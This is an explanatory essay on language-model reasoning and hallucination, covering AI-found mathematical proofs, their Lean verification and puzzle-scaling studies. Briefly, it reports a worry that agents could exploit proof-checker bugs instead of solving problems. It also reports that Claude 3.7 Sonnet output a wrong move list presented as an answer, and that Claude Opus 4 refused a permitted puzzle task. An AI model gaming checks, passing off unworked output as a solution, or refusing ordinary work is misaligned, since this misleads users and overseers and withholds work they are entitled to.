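# Whether large language models reason reliably, and how reasoning failures relate to hallucination

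## What it means for a language model to reason, to know and to hallucinate

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces new text in reply to a user's prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models have solved open research problems in mathematics but still fail some puzzles that most people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this uneven performance as "jagged". People who trust the models tend to describe them as reasoning, while people who distrust them tend to bring up hallucination. Some of this disagreement arises because researchers use both words in several senses.

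### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. For example, if the software picks "sat" after "The cat", the next run starts from "The cat sat". The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

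*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) writes a language model's operation as a function κ<sub>θ</sub>(· | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The function takes a context x of at most L tokens and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Text further back than L tokens does not affect the output.

Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model that continues text fluently. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly by training it on good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

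OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that sentences in the pre-training text are not labelled true or false. A model can still learn anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling or closing a bracket, from examples of fluent text. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the model's parameters don't hold that date, it will produce a wrong one in the correct form.

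### What a model stores, and where its knowledge stops

A model's stored knowledge, meaning the facts it learned in training, is in the same parameters it uses for everything else. Earlier research summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) places these facts largely in the network's feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table in that a pattern in the text acts as the key and the layer returns the associated content. This storage is limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which they could only memorize. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, far less than its training text.

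So some facts get in and others do not, and frequency has a lot to do with which. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of the results against publication databases. The quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, σ is the logistic function, and the Greek letters inside the brackets are fitted constants. Across 16 models from four families, size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation. References are a narrow kind of fact, and S is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in the training text, but the trend is consistent with a theoretical result. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives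 a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Nobody can simply inspect a model to see which facts it holds, so *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge by behaviour. A fact counts as accessible if the model answers correctly for at least one wording of the question, with no added hints and no retraining. This is a sensible definition of what a model knows, and it means that one wrong answer never proves the model doesn't know the fact.

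A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for *Claude Fable 5.1*, which was released on September 1, 2026. Developers could in principle keep training a model on newer text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that major updates are rare because new training can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model's knowledge also does not always end at a single date. When Pęzik and colleagues put 1,713 questions about recent news events to a range of models, Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped at two event dates, February 2023 and December 2024, and it declined to answer nearly half the questions about events between them. Many products get around the cutoff with retrieval, which fetches documents when a question comes in and adds them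 to the context but does not update the model's stored knowledge.

### What reasoning models add

In 2022 researchers noticed that language models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when prompted to write out intermediate steps first. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do this without prompting because developers train them to. The text they write before answering is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

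The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first listed three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean. The first model's justification came after its answer and so could not have influenced it, whereas the reasoning model's candidates and comparisons were all in its context when it answered.

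A trace can help because the model can use its own text as a scaffold, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) puts it. The paper also cites a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems with intermediate steps than without them.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as its example. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics exercise, and generates a trace followed by an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make outputs ending in correct answers more likely. Kempt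 and Lavie describe variants that also grade the intermediate steps, but when the reward depends only on the final answer, a muddled trace that ends in the right number receives the same reward as a sound one. Consistent with this, the DeepSeek version trained only by reinforcement learning tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces, and the company added further data and filtering to make them readable.

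A trace is therefore generated text like any other output. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "process faithfulness" to mean that the displayed reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. Many readers assume that it does, but it may not. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of the word "aha", which R1 sometimes wrote in the middle of a problem. In a person it would signal a sudden realisation, but in the model it only adds one more token to the context for the next run. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also do not publish raw traces, so users may see only a summary of the trace.

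### Three questions inside one dispute

"Can language models reason?" combines at least three questions. The first is whether a model can solve a hard problem at all, which a single verified solution is enough to show. The second is whether it solves such problems every time. If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each independent attempt, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only about a 35 percent chance of succeeding on all ten. That model would be useful for finding a proof, which takes only one success, but not for automating a payroll, which has to be right every time. The third question is whether the process that produces the model's answers should be called reasoning. A score alone can't show this, because a large enough table of memorized answers could also score perfectly.

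The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed often answer different questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. These two views are compatible, but Bubeck and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University disagree about how models reach their results. Bubeck holds that the model reasons as a human would, while Kambhampati accepts the results but suspects that models arrive at them by "approximate retrieval", which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

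Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking logically and systematically, and argues that language models do not do this because training rewards them for reproducing regularities in text. Some of those regularities look like logic, but in Højer's view nothing guarantees that the logic will hold. Kempt and Lavie argue that a model engages in a form of reasoning when it imitates a person thinking out loud, tests the results and revises them, though this reasoning is brittle because it lacks common sense and contact with the world.

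Both sides accept the same description of how the model works, and both expect it to fail in places where a careful person would not. They disagree about whether reasoning requires a mechanism that enforces logic or only behaviour that follows it. Højer offers a way to measure that behaviour. Changing a prompt without changing its logic, for example by swapping names, should move the model's output probabilities by no more than a small amount ε. Where a rule of logic leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. The smaller ε and δ are, the more the model behaves like something that reasons. This turns much of the argument about process into one about consistency, which experiments can test.

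Much of the question of how a model reaches its answers still stands, and it matters in practice. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the systems, including in fields where nobody can check the result by running a program. From here on, reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that each follow from what came before. Anyone who can read a reasoning trace can check whether the steps follow, but it is harder to establish whether the model used those steps to reach its conclusion, and doing so takes experiments.

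### Rival definitions of hallucination

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization research then adopted it for anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. As people began using language models to answer general questions, the usual meaning shifted to factual error. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". In one of their examples, a leading model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

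These two meanings can conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is correct by the factual standard but a hallucination by the summarization standard, because it departs from the passage.

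Liu and colleagues resolve the conflict by requiring whoever evaluates an answer to first specify a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence if two disagree. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that cannot be settled from the reference are "unknown" and do not count as hallucinations. Yu and colleagues also define hallucination relative to the task's reference frame, but they require claims to be supported rather than true. If a task requires every statement to be based on a supplied contract, a true statement drawn from another source does not meet their standard.

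Kim and colleagues would count an error as a hallucination only if it is stated confidently. Most other definitions are loose about this condition, and only a minority of the conference papers they audited impose it. If someone's birthday is in autumn, "15 June" and "I'm not sure, but perhaps 15 June" are equally wrong, but the second answer warns the reader to check, so their definition classes it as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. This seems right for anyone who has to act on the answers, since the harm comes from errors given without a warning.

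Whether faulty logic counts as hallucination is less settled. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. They class this as a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. But the question contains all the letters needed to answer it, so the error could just as naturally be called a counting mistake. Liu and colleagues want to limit the term to a wrong picture of the world, which excludes bad planning based on a correct picture. Yu and colleagues include invalid inferences in their survey of hallucination but record them separately from unsupported premises.

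The difficulty is clearest in an argument whose statements are all true but whose conclusion does not follow, such as "Some odd numbers are prime; 7 is odd; therefore 7 is prime." A fact-checker who goes through it claim by claim will find no error unless they also treat "therefore" as a claim. So the dispute is over whether a model can be wrong about the step from one statement to the next, as well as about the statements themselves.

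From here on, a hallucination means a confident statement that is false or unsupported by the evidence the task relies on. An invalid step is a fault in how statements connect, and it often produces a hallucination but is not itself one. If a user only asks whether 7 is prime, a correct answer is not a hallucination even when the argument behind it is bad, but if the user asks for a proof, the confident "therefore" is a hallucination because the conclusion lacks the support the task requires.

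### Four causes of a wrong answer

Hallucination, on this definition, describes what came out and leaves open how it came about. Yu and colleagues stress that one and the same wrong answer can arise from distinct failures, and that the final answer alone cannot show which repair it needs. Take the question whether the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is older than the novelist Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, whose birth year is 1959. Murakami's is 1949, so the answer is no. A model that answers yes may have gone wrong in any of these ways:

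1. Missing or outdated fact. The training data stopped before the announcement in October 2023, or barely covered it, and the model filled the gap with some older author.

2. Recall failure. The parameters do hold Fosse's win, but the question as worded does not bring it out, and a different wording would. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's redrawing of its administrative map in 2025, shows how easily this passes for ignorance: many models that have the new map still give the old one in reply to a plain question.

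3. Misused knowledge. Asked for each fact alone, in what are known as probe questions, the model correctly gives the winner and both birth years. In the course of the combined question it nevertheless works with a different author or a different year.

4. Invalid step. The trace contains Fosse, 1959 and 1949, all correct, and then concludes that Fosse is older because 1959 is the larger number. Probe questions would come back right here as well, so telling this apart from misused knowledge means finding the place in the trace where the error enters and seeing whether it is a wrong fact or a wrong inference.

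## What solved research problems show about reasoning ability

The most striking evidence that models can solve hard problems comes from mathematics, where a trained reader can check an argument without trusting its source. Models have improved quickly. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall that five years earlier, AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems.

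### From olympiad medals to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems that require written proofs. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI system worked on the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without tools or the internet. Scientific American reported that three former medalists graded its proofs. The system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. A Google DeepMind system got the same score, and 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher.

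Unlike olympiad problems, which have known solutions that talented teenagers can find in an afternoon, research problems have not been solved before. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. On October 6, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this conjecture implies many optimization problems are NP-hard even to approximate slightly better than a standard method does. In practice, nobody should expect a fast algorithm that finds these better approximations.

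On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem. The problem, as described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026), is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An internal model found a counterexample, an operator with no such subspace.

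Scores on fixed tests also rose. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), he reports that they reached 94 percent by September.

### What was new in the unit distance proof

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and Erdős got more by shrinking the grid.

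In a grid with spacing 1/5, two points are at distance 1 if they are a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically, where a² + b² = 25. That equation has 12 whole-number solutions, counting negative values, so each point far enough from the edge has 12 partners at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/65 (65 is 5 × 13), it has 36. Each further suitable prime p triples the number of partners but also puts p² times as many points in the same area. Since the primes get larger, each tripling requires a greater increase in the number of points. For n points, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>, where C is a constant and C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

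OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above 0, so the gain does not fade as n grows. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument, and their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), lets readers see where the new idea lies.

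The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Such numbers belong to a number field, a system that extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. This particular field has degree 2, meaning that two fractions specify each number in it. Erdős in effect stayed in this one field and brought in more primes. The model's proof lets the degree grow without limit. In the simplified version it runs as follows:

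1. Fix one prime, such as 101, and take a sequence of fields of growing degree 2f in which that prime splits into f pairs of factors.

2. Use the pairs to build numbers of absolute value 1. Each pair offers k + 1 choices, so there are at least (k + 1)<sup>f</sup>/h of these numbers, where k is a constant and h, the class number, measures how far unique factorization fails in the field. A higher degree now supplies the extra choices, and no larger primes are needed.

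3. Treat each element of the field as a point with f complex coordinates, and collect the points inside a box. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 moves every coordinate by exactly one unit, so a point well inside the box stays in it. Then keep only one coordinate, which is a point in the plane. The pairs are still one unit apart.

4. Count. There are at most A<sup>f</sup> points, and twice the number of unit pairs is at least B<sup>f</sup>, where A and B are constants and B is larger. The exponent is therefore at least log B/log A, which exceeds 1 by the same amount however large f becomes.

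The count works only if the root discriminant stays bounded as the degree rises. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown that suitable fields exist. The resulting exponent is 1 + δ, with δ only about 6.24 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but any fixed improvement disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton then raised δ to 0.014.

Most of the tools were old. Lenstra had used the same towers of fields to construct codes, and number theorists had used a counting argument much like the one in step 2. Alon and colleagues single out the growing degree of the fields as a new ingredient. An edited summary of the model's reasoning includes "Number fields deserve a closer look", after a passage suggesting that enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples. The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to take ever larger pieces of a single richer field, but according to Live in the Future, Sawin explained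 that this only recovers the old bound. A person would also have had to assume Erdős was wrong and spend serious time on a disproof. In *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

The model's own version was correct but clumsier than the one above. It used many primes where one would do, and Alon and colleagues call it "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

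### Could the model have seen the answer?

A model may reproduce a solution from its training data without working it out, even when the problem is listed as open. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had faced criticism for overstating GPT-5's role in solving other Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already published.

The unit distance result is hard to explain this way, because most experts believed the conjecture and nobody had published a counterexample. The Unique Games proof is an even clearer case. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked towards a proof for many years, as saying that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and uses neither the long code nor the short code, two constructions familiar in the field. People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As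 AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread, but their result was related work and not a proof of the conjecture.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tried to control for overlap by giving the unit distance problem to a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with internet access off. After 15 rounds, the system had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. This is weaker evidence than the original discovery because the experimenters already knew that the conjecture was false, but it suggests that more than one company's model could find the idea.

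A similar coincidence occurred on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of an n × n table of numbers, with a number of operations polynomial in n (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size was exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> n)) and OpenAI's was exp(Ω(log<sup>5/4</sup> n)). One would expect the bounds to match if both models had memorized a common source.

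### What a computer check covers

Mistakes in long proofs can be hard to spot, whether a person or an AI wrote them. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

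Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel rejects any proof that breaks these rules. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code. It is about 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

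The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers did over the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

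Using this many checkers makes sense because AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that some people worried an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

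A successful check covers only the formal text. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Someone who wants to rely on the written argument still has to read it, which can be difficult. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "impossible to read" without AI help, although a Lean certificate backs it.

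The check can also depend on assumptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof that takes two earlier theorems as given. The developers of the Lean version compared both theorems by hand with the original sources. The gap is modest because mathematicians had long relied on those theorems, but the computer did not verify the whole proof.

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the 372 problems in the October release. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

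### How many attempts failed

Announcements of solved problems tend to leave out the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent the same sum on without success. In the May announcement, OpenAI also reported only the one success from trying the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without giving the size of the collection.

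OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with results in the October release amount to roughly 9 percent. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63 percent of the 372, and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems posed. They also mention a 45 percent success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A gap that large is a reason not to assume that a success rate on one set of problems applies to another.

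Nobody guesses a long proof, so thousands of failures do not suggest that the successes were luck, even though a 9 percent success rate would be worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. The failures do matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the model's next answer. It would help that person to know how many of the other 3,600 or so problems ended with the model giving up and how many with a confident but wrong proof, but the success rate does not show this.

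Trials with a fixed set of problems prevent anyone from choosing the problems after seeing the results. The olympiad is one such trial, with five of six problems solved. First Proof, a challenge from leading mathematicians, is closer to research. The mathematicians had solved its ten problems but never published the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the company ran an internal model on all ten. According to The Stack, OpenAI thought the model might have solved five. The rules barred human help, but OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear records of the transcripts, so the score does not measure what the model could do alone. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* describes stricter rules under which referees review the proofs anonymously and the organisers publish every report, including rejections.

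### How much came from people, and from how many agents

Human help can be slight or decisive, and in the Riemann case it was substantial. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began with an easier version of the question, then steered Claude towards a setting where two ideas might combine. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but much weaker evidence of what the model would have done if an amateur had given it the problem.

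The October results are better evidence on that point. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, or one model working on its own. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average effort as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. However, OpenAI published reasoning summaries for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account for most of them. The unit distance proof also came from one attempt by one model, according to Alon and colleagues, and people then worked with another OpenAI system to improve the exposition.

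OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). An earlier TechSpot headline reports that the effort used 10,000 agents over 88 hours. Systems of this kind can use ordinary software to carry progress from one agent to the next. *Stellar Colosseum*, for example, passes partial results, objections and failed attempts into each new round. The whole system then produces the success, so a person who asks one model a single question should not expect the same performance.

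### Right for the wrong reasons

These checks don't show how a model finds a proof, so they don't rule out Kambhampati's suspicion that models work by "approximate retrieval". In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati argued that a model learns from many examples of what reasoning steps look like, imitates them, and puts together a plausible result that something else can then verify. This would explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers during training.

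Experiments partly support the suspicion. When Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable trace. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest commercial models.

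This worry is serious for questions with short answers, because a model can get a bare "yes" right through luck or memory. A proof, however, includes the reasons in the answer. Once Lean has accepted every step, the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever happened inside the network. Memorization in the plain sense also cannot explain a checked proof of a new theorem, because nobody had written a proof for the model to recite.

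Kambhampati's suspicion is subtler than that, and it still partly holds, because the unit distance proof does join known pieces. But finding the proof also required picking those pieces out of all of mathematics, seeing that they bore on a question about points in the plane, and making the details fit. Human mathematicians also work largely with known tools, and the number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine who checked the proof, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". If approximate retrieval can do all this, describing models that way no longer gives much reason to expect them to fail on hard problems. It still gives a reason for caution in fields where no program can check the answer, since the training may have worked less well there.

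Solving a problem does not by itself show how a model solved it. Melanie Mitchell and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, both told Quanta Magazine that in the 1990s people found it hard to imagine brute-force search beating Garry Kasparov at chess. A computer did beat him, but its win did not show that it played the way he did.

The checked proofs show that language models can reach new, correct conclusions through long chains of valid steps, but they don't show how often a model will do so. The 9 percent on open problems and the 94 percent on FrontierMath each apply to one set of problems under particular conditions, and neither predicts how a model will handle an ordinary question or even an easy puzzle.

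## What puzzles and altered questions show about reasoning failures

It is hard to tell why a model fails at a long proof, because so much can go wrong in it. To find where reasoning fails, researchers often use small artificial questions and change one thing at a time.

One test makes a puzzle larger but keeps its rules the same. A person who has learned long multiplication can use it on both three-digit and five-digit numbers, though more slowly and with a few more mistakes on the longer ones. If a model's accuracy drops sharply at a certain size, it may have learned to handle the sizes in its training data without learning a procedure that works at every size. Another test keeps the size and logic the same but changes the names, numbers or wording. A model that relies on the logic should score about the same on every version, which is close to what Højer's ε measures.

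Puzzles and altered questions contain everything the solver needs, apart from everyday knowledge such as what a sister is. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to come from a missing or outdated fact, so an invalid reasoning step is a more likely cause.

### Four puzzles that grow

The best-known test of the first kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned to puzzles because they had doubts about mathematics benchmarks. Models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people found the 2025 edition easier. One possible explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. Puzzles also let an experimenter set the difficulty exactly. The researchers chose four:

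- Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks, largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping. A row holds n red checkers, an empty space and n blue checkers. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
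- River Crossing. A group of n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World. The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and may move only the top block of a stack.

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a solver moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, so n disks take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1, and ten disks take 1,023.

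Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write a reasoning trace with closely related models that do not. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. None of these models is newer than early 2025. Each made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. An attempt failed if any move was illegal.

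### Three regimes and a fall in effort

On the smallest puzzles, models without a reasoning trace did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds scored zero once the puzzles were large enough, though the reasoning models reached zero at slightly larger sizes. The pattern was the same when the researchers gave both kinds the same number of tokens, which let the models without a trace make more attempts.

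Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. But the scientist and author Gary Marcus points out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the model got less than 80 percent right with seven disks and almost nothing right with eight.

The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew but, surprisingly, became shorter again near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how much a reasoning model gains from more computation.

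The researchers also used the simulator to check the candidate solutions in Claude's traces. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In one trace for the two-disk tower, it wrote down the right three moves at once and then went over them six more times. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after exploring wrong ones. On large puzzles, no candidate was correct.

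Models made their first mistake at surprisingly different points. On a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude typically made about 100 correct moves before an illegal one. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it went wrong by about the fourth. Models sometimes failed before move 50 on a twelve-disk tower, though they got past move 100 on a ten-disk one. A program that follows the Hanoi procedure should not fail sooner on a taller tower, so the models probably were not following one procedure consistently.

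### Output limits and models that decline

Lawsen (2025) quickly replied to the study with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke. However, many people shared it as a genuine rebuttal, and some of its points are correct, so each point is worth checking separately.

One point concerns space. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move, which gives the following lengths for the final list alone:

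| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks or more. The first version of the Apple study went up to 20 disks and wrongly counted these attempts as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the towers above 12 disks. But accuracy collapsed at about eight disks, where the list takes up only 4 percent of the limit. Lawsen concedes in a revised version of the comment that the collapse came well before the models reached the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move on the eight-disk tower typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255.

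A better explanation for some of the failures is that the models did not work through the whole solution. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), the software engineer Sean Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle. Early in its trace, the model calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that producing them all by hand was "impossible", and began looking for a shortcut. Lawrence Chan repeated part of the study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). From nine disks upwards, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through the algorithm. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly refused the task.

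This explains the shorter traces more simply than a basic limit on reasoning does. A model that gives up on working through a thousand moves will write less than one that works through a hundred. That explanation doesn't excuse the result, because a list of moves in the requested format looks like an answer. Someone who copied only the list from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply would have had no sign that it was wrong, whereas a plain refusal would have warned them.

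The tedium of listing moves also doesn't explain the failures on shorter puzzles. Models collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 boat trips. Goedecke later added a note to the critique saying that readers' best objection was that it focused on the Tower of Hanoi, when models had failed earlier on puzzles with far fewer moves.

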